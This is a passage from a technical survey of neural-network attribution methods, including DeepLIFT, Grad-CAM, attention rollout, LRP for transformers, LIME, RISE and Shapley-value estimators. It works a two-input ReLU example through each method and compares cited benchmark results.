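The gamma rule also breaks the axiom about equivalent networks. Suppose a second network makes two copies of x1 and computes max(0, 13·x1 − 10·x1 + x2 − 5), which equals the original two-input function when the inputs aren't negative. At (1, 4), with γ = 0.25 and the bias left out, the gamma rule gives the inputs scores of (6/7, 8/7) in the original network and (10/9, 8/9) in the second, which reverses their order. The extra terms cancel at every input, so someone who wants to know what a loan decision depended on has little reason to care about them. A defender of the rule can reply that the networks do reach the output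 differently, and that an explanation based on layers ought to reflect this.

### Differences from a baseline

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, explains how each neuron's value differs between two runs of the network, one on the input and one on a baseline. For a ReLU neuron, the "rescale" rule divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its summed input, and uses this ratio in place of the slope in an otherwise ordinary backward pass.

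With (0, 0) as the baseline in the two-input example, the total rises from −5 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio of the output's change to the total's is 2/7. The inputs added 3 and 4 to the total, so their scores are (6/7, 8/7). The bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so completeness holds without special treatment of the bias. The jump also disappears. At (1, 2.01), the scores are about (0.006, 0.004).

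Integrated Gradients gave the same pair because the average slope of a single neuron along the straight path equals this ratio. The two methods can give different results in deeper networks. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each neuron separately and combines the averages in one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network and needs many passes.

DeepLIFT also handles saturation. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) equals 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1. Its gradient there is zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so using gradients or removing one input at a time gives both inputs a score of zero. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 1/2.

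Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate a weakness of the rescale rule with the function min(x1, x2). At (1, 3), the rule attributes the whole output to x1, as Integrated Gradients did. They therefore add a rule called RevealCancel, which treats a neuron's positive and negative contributions separately and averages over the two possible orders of adding them. In this example, it attributes 1/2 to each input.

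The user still has to choose the baseline. For handwritten digits on a black background, Shrikumar and colleagues use zeros. For DNA, they use the typical frequencies of the four letters, or they use several shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines and average the scores.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse maps

Both methods go all the way back to the pixels, but Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops at a late layer and uses the values there directly. In an image network, a convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids showing how strongly each learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most meaningful, often parts of objects, and it still records their positions, which the fully connected layers after it lose.

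The calculation for class c has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every feature map.
2. Average the gradient over each map k to get a single weight, α_k.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative values with zero.
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose that the layer has just two maps of 2 by 2. The gradients average 0.5 over map 1 and −0.25 over map 2.

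| Position | Map 1 | Gradient | Map 2 | Gradient | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.4 | −0.25 | 0 |

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps made without this step located objects less accurately. Dropping these values also means that a Grad-CAM map can't show evidence against a class. Averaging the gradients loses information too, because all positions in a feature map get the same weight even when their gradients differ.

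An earlier method, class activation mapping, needs no gradients because it takes its weights directly from the network. It works only if the network averages each final feature map into one number and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained, which raised the classification error by about three percentage points in one comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues. Grad-CAM gives the same weights for networks that meet this requirement and also works on others.

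The last layer of many image networks is a 7-by-7 grid, which gives one score for each 32-by-32 block of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. Enlarging the map fills in the pixels by interpolating between neighbouring scores, so a smooth outline around a goose's neck comes from the interpolation. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14-by-14 grids, which give 16-by-16 blocks. To recover fine detail, they multiplied the map by a pixel-level gradient map, computed by discarding negative gradients during backpropagation.

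Grad-CAM's reputation rests largely on how well it finds objects. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs. One of their tests checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Grad-CAM passed for 98% of the photographs, but the objects are large and central, so a random point passes 61% of the time. They also measured how much of the map's total score lay within the object's exact outline, which was 58% for Grad-CAM and 18% for a random map. Grad-CAM therefore does find the object, but much less precisely than one would assume from the 98% pass rate. Both tests also assume that the network relies on the object itself. If a network recognises geese by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and should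 fail both tests.

### Attention weights as explanations

Most of this work assumed convolutional networks or simple stacks of neurons. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, split the input into tokens, which are word pieces or square patches of an image. An attention layer gives each token a set of weights over the tokens. These weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of vectors called values, one per token. The weights depend on the input, and they look like an attribution that needs no further computation.

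Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights mostly don't explain a model's predictions. Across a range of language tasks, the weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based importance scores. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output similar. They found many very different sets of weights that led to essentially the same prediction.

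Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. A model may still have used its attention weights even if other weights would have worked. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they found that on some of the datasets, models whose attention weights were all fixed to be equal did about as well as the originals, so swapping the weights on such a task is bound to make little difference. They also transferred the learned weights to a simpler network, which then did better than when it learned on its own, showing that the weights carried information about the words.

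The same survey describes a third study from 2019, which removed words in order of their attention weights. The words with the largest weights usually influenced the output more than those with the smallest, but changing the decision often required removing many words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

Much of this dispute concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and have a single attention layer. The case against raw weights is stronger for transformers. A weight measures how much of a token's value vector enters the average, not how that vector affects the output. If one word has a weight of 0.9 and its vector would add 0.1 to the score, while another has a weight of 0.1 and its vector would add 5, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5. A weight also has no sign and isn't specific to any class.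 After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of several tokens.

Attention rollout accounts for the mixing. It averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the connection that carries each token past the attention step, and then multiplies the results across all layers. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout on the image transformer ViT-B/16 put its highest score inside the object's box for 64% of the photographs, barely above the 61% for a random point. It was the most stable method on that model under small changes to the input. Rollout ignores the class scores, so it produces the same map for "goose" as for "swan".

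### Propagation rules for transformers

Relevance propagation starts from a particular output, so it doesn't have this problem, but its basic rule fails at two places in attention layers. The first is the multiplication of weights by values. When a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8, the result is 4, but gradient times input assigns 4 to each factor, 8 in total. The second is normalisation, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size. Doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, so gradient times input sums to exactly zero over the vector's entries.

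*Playing the network backward* (2026) distinguishes two ways of handling attention. One group of rules treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values, so the value in the example gets the full 4. AttnLRP (2024) gives 2 each to the weight and the value, and continues back through the calculation that produced the weights. Both approaches treat the scale factor in the normalisation as a constant.

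If the attention weights are held fixed, the explanation covers what the model did with the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them. AttnLRP covers both, but it splits relevance equally between multiplied factors, which is hard to justify. With three factors, the result depends on which two are multiplied first. In (a·b)·c, c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each, while in a·(b·c), a gets half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this kind of dependence as a reason why AttnLRP can disagree with the effect of removing a token.

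Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared the rules on a task where the explanation has a plausible right answer. The model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the output to be explained is the difference between their raw scores. The explanation should point to the verb's subject. The table gives the percentage of correctly answered sentences in which one of the explanation's two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, a related method, splits the output into contributions from each layer, also with fixed attention weights.

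| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not applicable | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| LRP with fixed attention | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Plain gradient (size only) | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

No method is best in every case, and results were similar for the larger models of the three families. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the ranking changes, since the networks have mostly similar parts. The gap between the last rows and the rest is easier to interpret. Arras and colleagues prove that LRP and AttnLRP are gradient times input, computed with a backward pass that treats a few operations differently. On Llama, these changes raise the result from 36.5% to 88.4%. The task assumes that the model relies on the subject. This is reasonable for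 correct answers but not certain, because a nearby word can also reveal the number.

A method can conserve less relevance and still locate objects better. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the output's relevance remained after being propagated back through image transformers. The rule with fixed attention kept 0.82 of it and AttnLRP's treatment only 0.29, yet AttnLRP's treatment located objects better on one standard model. They chose the fixed-attention rule because they want scores that add up to the prediction. Someone who only needs to rank patches might reasonably choose AttnLRP's treatment.

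*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier rules also lose the relevance assigned to the position information that transformers attach to each token. It adds rules that collect this relevance separately, so that a word can get credit for its position as well as its identity.

### What these methods need from the model

LRP and DeepLIFT need every intermediate value in the network, while Grad-CAM needs the values from one layer. LRP also needs a suitable rule for each kind of operation, which is why Captum's developers had to switch networks in the swan tutorial.

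New architectures keep adding operations. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of seven image transformers, because the published rules don't cover the kinds of attention in the other six. Grad-CAM ran on all seven, but not without problems. In ViT-B/16, the classifier reads only a special extra token, so the final grid of patches receives no gradient and Grad-CAM usually uses an earlier step in the last block. On the larger of two EfficientViT models, which use a form of attention that needs less computation, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the object's box for 55% of the photographs, below the rate for a random point. *HiLRP*, a later paper by the same lead author, attributes this to a missing final grid, but the earlier benchmark had checked and found a 7-by-7 grid. The benchmark's explanation is more convincing: each position in EfficientViT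 draws on the whole image, so the grid is flatter and its peak is a poor guide to location.

*HiLRP* tries to avoid a new derivation for each model. It breaks attention layers down into four types of operation (linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements) and gives each type a rule, so covering a new model mostly means labelling its parts by type. On EfficientViT, its highest score fell inside the object for 97% of the photographs. However, state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the input, would need a fifth rule, and EfficientViT needed its own setting of γ for the convolutional layers.

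Mistakes in applying the rules are easy to miss. When Nishankar and colleagues extended the older rules to five newer image transformers without adding any for the new operations, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The maps still highlighted the objects, because some scores are higher than others even when they add up to zero. A single normalisation layer that the software doesn't recognise can cause this without an error message, so their code checks every normalisation layer and stops if one has no rule.

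## Explaining by removing parts of the input

In removal methods, a feature matters if removing it changes the output. These methods only require running the model on altered inputs, so they need no rules for individual layers. But some need thousands of runs for one photograph, and an exact answer can need more runs than any computer could finish.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

The three choices in the framework of Covert and colleagues (removal, behaviour and summary) are enough to specify each of the 26 methods completely.

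Most networks accept only complete inputs, so methods usually replace a removed feature with a baseline value, and the explanation can depend heavily on the value chosen. A few methods instead train a separate model for every set of features. This avoids artificial inputs, but the explanation then compares several models instead of describing a single one with fixed weights.

The behaviour is usually the prediction for one input, but it can be the error. Suppose a patch of water in the swan photograph makes "goose" more likely. The patch gets a positive score if the behaviour is the probability of "goose", but a negative score if the behaviour is how close the model comes to the correct label, because the patch makes the mistake worse. Averaging the error over a whole dataset turns the same procedure into a global explanation.

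Together, these two choices define a function v(S), the value of the chosen behaviour when the model gets only the features in the set S. For the two-input example, max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 5) at (1, 4) with (0, 0) as the baseline, v has four values:

| Features kept | Input to the model | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 4) | 2 |

A removal method uses only these four numbers, which are symmetric in x1 and x2. Every method below therefore gives the two inputs equal scores, even though their weights and values differ. Only the size of the scores varies between methods.

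With d features, v has 2^d values, which is too many to show, so a method has to condense them. Most methods give each feature a score. Others pick a small set of features that keeps the output high, for example by maximising v(S) − λ·|S|, where |S| is the number of features kept and λ is the penalty per feature. Covert and colleagues warn that such a set may contain only one of several features that carry the same information, which can mislead a reader into thinking the others are irrelevant.

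### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion is the simplest way to condense v. It scores each feature by how far the output drops when that feature alone is missing:

score_i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier recognised the object in a photograph or just its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel. Covering parts of the input is useful because it tests their effect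 on the prediction directly, and a strong response inside the network does not guarantee a strong effect.

In the two-input example, removing either input lowers the output from 2 to 0, so occlusion gives (2, 2). The scores add up to 4, twice the output, because the output depends on both inputs and each gets credit for all of it. When inputs duplicate each other, as in the saturation example for DeepLIFT, the scores add up to less than the output. If either of two geese in a photograph is enough for the prediction, both score close to zero.

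Both results correctly describe what would happen if one feature were missing. They are misleading only if read as each feature's share of the output. A method has to remove several features at once to divide the output sensibly among them.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*, hides random combinations of regions and scores each pixel by the average output when the pixel is visible. For a photograph I and N random masks M_1, …, M_N, the score of a pixel p is

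score(p) = (1 / (N · m)) × the sum over i of f(I × M_i) · M_i(p)

Here f is the probability of the class, M_i(p) is how visible mask i leaves pixel p, from 0 to 1, and m is the average visibility, which is 0.5 in the paper's experiments. The map is thus an average of the masks in which those that leave the probability high count for more.

To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shift it by a random distance. They avoid switching individual pixels on and off because that would create a speckled image, and small changes of that kind can greatly alter a network's output. It would also make the number of possible masks enormous. They used 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

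Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that black sheep were rare in the training data, though the map alone can't confirm that.

In the two-input example, the masks that keep x1 give outputs of 0 and 2, which average to 1. The same holds for x2, so the RISE scores are (1, 1). If the function had a third input that it ignored, RISE would give that input a score of 0.5, the average output over all the masks. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the other scores in the same map. Covert and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value, a similar score from game theory, subtracts the average output when the input is absent, so an ignored input scores exactly zero.

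### Fitting a linear surrogate

LIME goes a step further and uses the masks as data for a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the trained model near one input, and present the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or segments of similar colour.
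2. Switch off random sets of parts and run the model on each altered input z.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight shrinks.
4. Select K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear function g of those K parts by minimising the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

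Limiting the explanation to K parts keeps it short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier (not a neural network) that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, the explanation consisted largely of header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same headers, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

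The surrogate can fail in two ways. First, its parts may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, a list of image segments can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. Second, the model may be far from linear even close to the input. LIME has an advantage over RISE in the second case, because users can check the surrogate's fit by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs on the altered inputs.

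The two-input example shows such a misfit, because no linear function can match the model's outputs for all four masks. An unweighted linear fit gives coefficients of (1, 1) and an intercept of −0.5. It predicts 1.5 for the original input, where the model gives 2, and 0.5 for each mask that keeps one input, where the model gives 0.

The coefficients also depend on the weights. If each removed input halves a mask's weight, the coefficients rise to about (1.33, 1.33) and the prediction for the original input rises to 1.78. If the weight shrinks faster still, the coefficients approach (2, 2), the same as for occlusion. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a fit without a penalty on the coefficients, equal weights give Banzhaf values, while counting only the complete input and the masks with one feature missing gives occlusion scores. Because σ controls how fast the weights shrink, it changes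 what LIME measures.

### Shapley values

Game theorists faced the same problem in deciding how a group should divide a joint profit among its members. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the members one at a time, crediting each with the increase in profit when they join, and averaging each member's credit over all possible orders.

In the two-input example, x1 can join before x2 or after it. In either order, the first input adds nothing and the second adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 and x2 attributions of 1 each, which sum to the output.

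For d features the formula is

φ_i = the sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The difference on the right is what feature i adds to the features in S. The factor before it is the fraction of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

With three features, occlusion, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value can all give different scores. Suppose the output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives each feature 1, the Banzhaf value gives each 1/4, and the Shapley value gives each 1/3, so only the Shapley values add up to the output of 1.

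In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) described LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and several older methods in a common form, where an explanation is a constant plus a score for each feature present. They required that the constant and scores add up to the model's output, that an absent feature score zero, and that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Only Shapley values satisfy all three requirements. Lundberg and Lee call these scores SHAP values when v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S.

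The theorem is a strong argument for Shapley values over other summaries of the same v, but it doesn't determine v, which depends on how features are removed. A different removal method gives different Shapley values with the same guarantee. The theorem also covers only inputs that are either present or absent. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness too, but it gives (6/7, 8/7) in the two-input example because it also uses the function's values between the baseline and the input.

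Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because it divides the whole output and accounts for how features work together, but they say the Banzhaf value may suit some purposes better. If two features are merged, the Banzhaf value of the merged feature is the sum of the original two, which isn't generally true of Shapley values. This could matter for photographs, where the division into segments is arbitrary. Because the Shapley value divides the output fairly among features, it can differ from the drop in output when one feature is removed. In the two-input example, removing a feature with a Shapley value of 1 would lower the output by 2, so occlusion is more useful to a loan applicant who wants to know the effect of one missing document.

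### Turning the average into a regression

An exact Shapley value needs the model's output for every possible set of features. What a feature adds may depend on any combination of the others, and without knowledge of the model's structure, no output can be worked out from the rest. Many orders of adding features share the same sets, so d features require 2^d runs, far fewer than the number of orders. That is 1,024 runs for 10 features, about a million for 20, and about 563 trillion for a photograph divided into 49 parts, which would take about 18,000 years at a thousand runs per second. Sarpong and Commey add that the output for a single set can itself require an average over many replacement values, which multiplies the number of runs.

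Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids going through the orders by changing the weights in LIME's regression. It drops the penalty on the coefficients and gives a mask that keeps |S| of the d features the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of masks of that size. With these weights, the coefficients of the best linear fit are exactly the Shapley values. For ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or removes one has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Masks near the two extremes count most because they show the effect of individual features most clearly. LIME's weights, by contrast, are highest only near the complete input.

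The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the complete input, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match the model exactly at those two points. In the two-input example, the intercept must therefore be 0 and the coefficients must add up to 2. The other two masks keep one input each. They have equal weights and the model outputs 0 for both, so the best-fitting coefficients are (1, 1). The fit then predicts 1 for both masks instead of 0, which shows that a surrogate can give exact Shapley values even when it fits the model poorly.

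The regression gives a usable estimate for all the features together from a sample of masks, but the exact calculation still covers all 2^d masks. The table compares the methods for a photograph divided into 49 parts, using typical values for settings the user can choose.

| Method | Score for each feature | Model runs | Scores at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop when removed alone | 50 | (2, 2) |
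| RISE | Average output when kept | 4,000 to 8,000 | (1, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights | Coefficient of a linear fit | 1,000 to 5,000 | (1, 1), intercept −0.5 |
| Exact Shapley value | Average contribution over all orders | 563 trillion | (1, 1) |
| KernelSHAP | Estimate of the Shapley value | About 5,000, at 100 per part | (1, 1) with all masks |

The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model as well as on the number of runs. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a model made of a thousand decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while a prediction by Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes.

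### Why two runs give different scores

Occlusion gives the same scores every time it is run on the same model and input. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP use random masks, so their explanations differ slightly between runs.

In the two-input example, RISE scores x1 by averaging outputs that are 0 or 2 with equal probability. With 20 masks, about ten keep x1, and the average typically differs from the true score of 1 by about 0.3. With 2,000 masks, the typical error is about 0.03, so using a hundred times as many masks makes the estimate ten times as accurate. The true scores of x1 and x2 are equal, so chance determines which one ranks higher in a particular run.

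An average score over many photographs can be stable even when individual maps are noisy. When Petsiuk and colleagues repeated their evaluation of RISE on ResNet-50 three times, one of their quality scores, averaged over ImageNet's validation photographs, varied by only about half a percent. They also report that some individual maps contain visible background noise, especially when objects differ in size.

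Regression can be less reliable than averaging when there are few masks. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) applied both to the same kinds of random masks. LIME's linear fit scored less than half as well as RISE's averages with 50 masks but slightly better with 400. The fit probably did poorly with 50 masks because fitting about 49 segments involves about 50 unknowns, which 50 masks barely determine. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already argued that LIME's users should not overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting the surrogate.

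In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) measured how much of KernelSHAP's error is random. They explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times and compared the results with scores from a very large sample. Nearly all the error was variation between runs, with almost no bias, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of masks. This makes it possible to estimate the error during the calculation. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard deviation among the scores is below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The same estimate provides confidence intervals, which the original KernelSHAP lacked. These intervals cover only sampling error, so a badly chosen baseline would not make them wider.

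Covert and Lee also reduced the error by pairing each mask they drew with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask removes. Across four datasets, this paired sampling cut the number of runs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of nine on average, with factors between 2.5 and 14.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* why pairing each mask with its complement works so well. They split v into an odd part, [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2, and prove that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the two-input example, raising the output of both single-input masks from 0 to 0.5 changes only the even part, so the Shapley values remain (1, 1). With paired masks, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part no longer adds error.

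### Fewer runs

Much of the recent work replaces KernelSHAP's linear function with a more flexible surrogate. Fast algorithms can calculate exact Shapley values for some kinds of model, such as decision trees. An estimator can therefore run the network on a few thousand masks, train a set of trees to predict the outputs and calculate the trees' Shapley values. However, the trees' predictions never match the network's outputs perfectly, and more runs may not remove the resulting error. RegressionMSR adds a correction for the difference between the two.

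Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, uses trees only to find the combinations of features that matter, then fits a regression to the odd part of v. They compared 11 estimators on eight tasks with about 100 runs per feature. On the largest task, crime data with 101 features, the mean squared error was 0.13 for OddSHAP, 0.56 for RegressionMSR, 0.75 for LeverageSHAP (an improved KernelSHAP) and 2.7 for averaging over random orders. Trees without a correction had an error of 5.3, so the correction matters more than the trees' flexibility. OddSHAP had the best average rank, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two tasks with transformers, a text classifier with 14 features and an image classifier with 16.

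Another way to reduce the number of runs is to choose the masks one by one. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to the outputs so far, and then evaluates the mask that should reveal most about the Shapley values. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each value of v takes a long time to compute, for instance because it requires retraining a model. *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses the odd part of v to get the same estimates from half as many observations, and reduces the time spent choosing masks by up to three orders of magnitude. Given equal total time, it beat the best fixed-sampling methods when a single evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. A small image network runs much faster than that, so simple random masks remain the sensible choice there.

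Learned explainers do the slow computation in advance by training a second network to produce explanations. Covert and colleagues describe several such methods, including CXPlain, which learns from explanations already calculated by removing features. After training, the second network produces each new explanation in a single forward pass. Covert and colleagues expected more methods to take this approach because it can make removal-based explanations as fast as gradient-based ones. But the second network can make mistakes of its own, particularly on unusual inputs, and a user who wants to check a score has to go back to the slow method of removing features.

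Another way to handle the 2^d outputs is to look for the few combinations of inputs that matter. In the two-input example, if z1 and z2 are 1 for inputs that are present and 0 for inputs that are absent, the output for every mask is 2·z1·z2. A single interaction with value 2 describes all four outputs exactly, which no list of separate scores can do. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its inputs, which gives (1, 1) here and hides the fact that the inputs affect the output only together.

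*SPEX* (2025) searches for such interactions in the inputs of language models and works with about a thousand features, far too many for methods that check every possible pair or triple. It relies on nearly all interactions being close to zero. In a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also uses the fact that a strong interaction among several features usually comes with strong effects of smaller groups of them, a pattern that decision trees capture easily. It needed a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX* and reproduced the language models' outputs on masked texts 20% more faithfully than methods that score features separately. That comparison favours any method that allows interactions, since they give it more ways to fit the outputs. Removing the features *ProxySPEX* selected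 also changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by the separate-scoring methods, which is more convincing evidence.

### Removing words and sentences from a prompt

For language models, removal methods usually keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it is after an altered prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines the score of a word piece as

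A = log [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt without the piece) ]

If removing a piece of the input cuts the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.3, the piece's score is log 2, or about 0.69. A negative score means the answer becomes more likely without the piece. This is occlusion applied to the log-probability, so it shares occlusion's weakness of underrating repeated information. If a contract gives the same date in two places, removing either one barely affects the answer, so both get low scores.

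Walker and Ewetz describe three established methods, which differ in what they remove and what they measure. One replaces a sentence with copies of the token that marks the end of a text and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Context length probing makes the same kind of replacement but measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next words. Suppose removing a sentence leaves the probability of the answer "goose" at 0.4 but shifts most of the remaining probability from "swan" to "duck". The first method would measure no effect, while context length probing would measure a large one. The third method, ReaGent, inserts plausible words predicted by RoBERTa, a smaller language model, so that the model being explained doesn't receive text unlike anything it was trained on.

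Removing larger units of text reduces the number of possible combinations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME's approach to whole sentences. It deletes random sets of sentences, joins the rest, sends the shortened prompt to the model and fits a weighted Lasso regression to a number that describes the response. For N sentences it uses 2^N combinations or 1,000, whichever is smaller, so it covers every combination for up to nine sentences. A typical prompt in the study has 15 to 24 sentences, and for 20 sentences 1,000 combinations are about 0.1% of the total. Sentences are also easier to read than word pieces, but a score for a whole sentence doesn't show whether the model used the name, the number or the "not" in it.

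The number of runs is a problem even when checking scores from another method. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests explanations of models that reason in words about an image and a question. Removing tokens one at a time would take one run per token, so the test ranks the tokens by their scores and removes them in at most 20 groups. It blurs the selected image regions, replaces the selected words in the question with a padding token and leaves the model's written reasoning unchanged.

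The reasoning must stay fixed if the scores are meant to explain it, but fixing it hides the indirect influence that the graphs of Walker and Ewetz are meant to capture. Once the model has written that the traffic light is red, blurring the light may hardly affect the probability of the answer "stop". Generating new reasoning after each removal would avoid this, but it takes longer, and the new text may differ for reasons unrelated to the missing part.

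## Which pipeline choices change the explanation

Anyone running one of these methods must also choose a baseline, a feature unit and a number of samples. Software supplies defaults for most of these settings, so it is easy to report only the method's name. The table compares the methods on the two-input example, max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 5) at (1, 4), with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one.

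| Method | Access needed | Model calls | Usual feature unit | Completeness | Random | Scores at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 backward pass | Pixel or word piece | No | No | (3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1 backward pass | Pixel or word piece | Only in ReLU networks without biases | No | (3, 4) |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 backward passes | Pixel | No | Yes | (2.2, 0.7) |
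| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 2,000 backward passes | Pixel or word piece | Yes | No | (6/7, 8/7) |
| LRP, basic rule | Every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel or word piece | Only with the biases' share | No | (3, 4) |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | Every layer | 2 forward, 1 backward | Pixel or DNA letter | Yes | No | (6/7, 8/7) |
| Grad-CAM | One layer and its gradients | 1 backward pass | Grid cell | No | No | None (needs feature maps) |
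| Occlusion | Output only | 1 per part, plus 1 | Square or segment | No | No | (2, 2) |
| RISE | Output only | 4,000 to 8,000 | Pixel, from a coarse grid | No | Yes | (1, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights | Output only | 1,000 to 5,000 | Segment or word | No | Yes | (1, 1) |
| KernelSHAP | Output only | About 100 per part | Segment or column | Yes | Yes | (1, 1) |

Even for a single neuron, the method can change which input ranks first, since only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad put x1 at the top. But changing the baseline can alter the scores far more than switching from Integrated Gradients to Shapley values does.

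### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give all the credit to x2, with scores of (0, 2). If it is (0, 4), both give all the credit to x1, with scores of (2, 0). A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline can't contribute to the difference in output. We can't use completeness, or the common advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero, to decide which of the three baselines is right, because the model outputs 0 at all of them. The baseline can also change the sign of a score. With a baseline of (2, 4), where the output is 5, x1 scores −3 because x1 is lower in the input than in the baseline.

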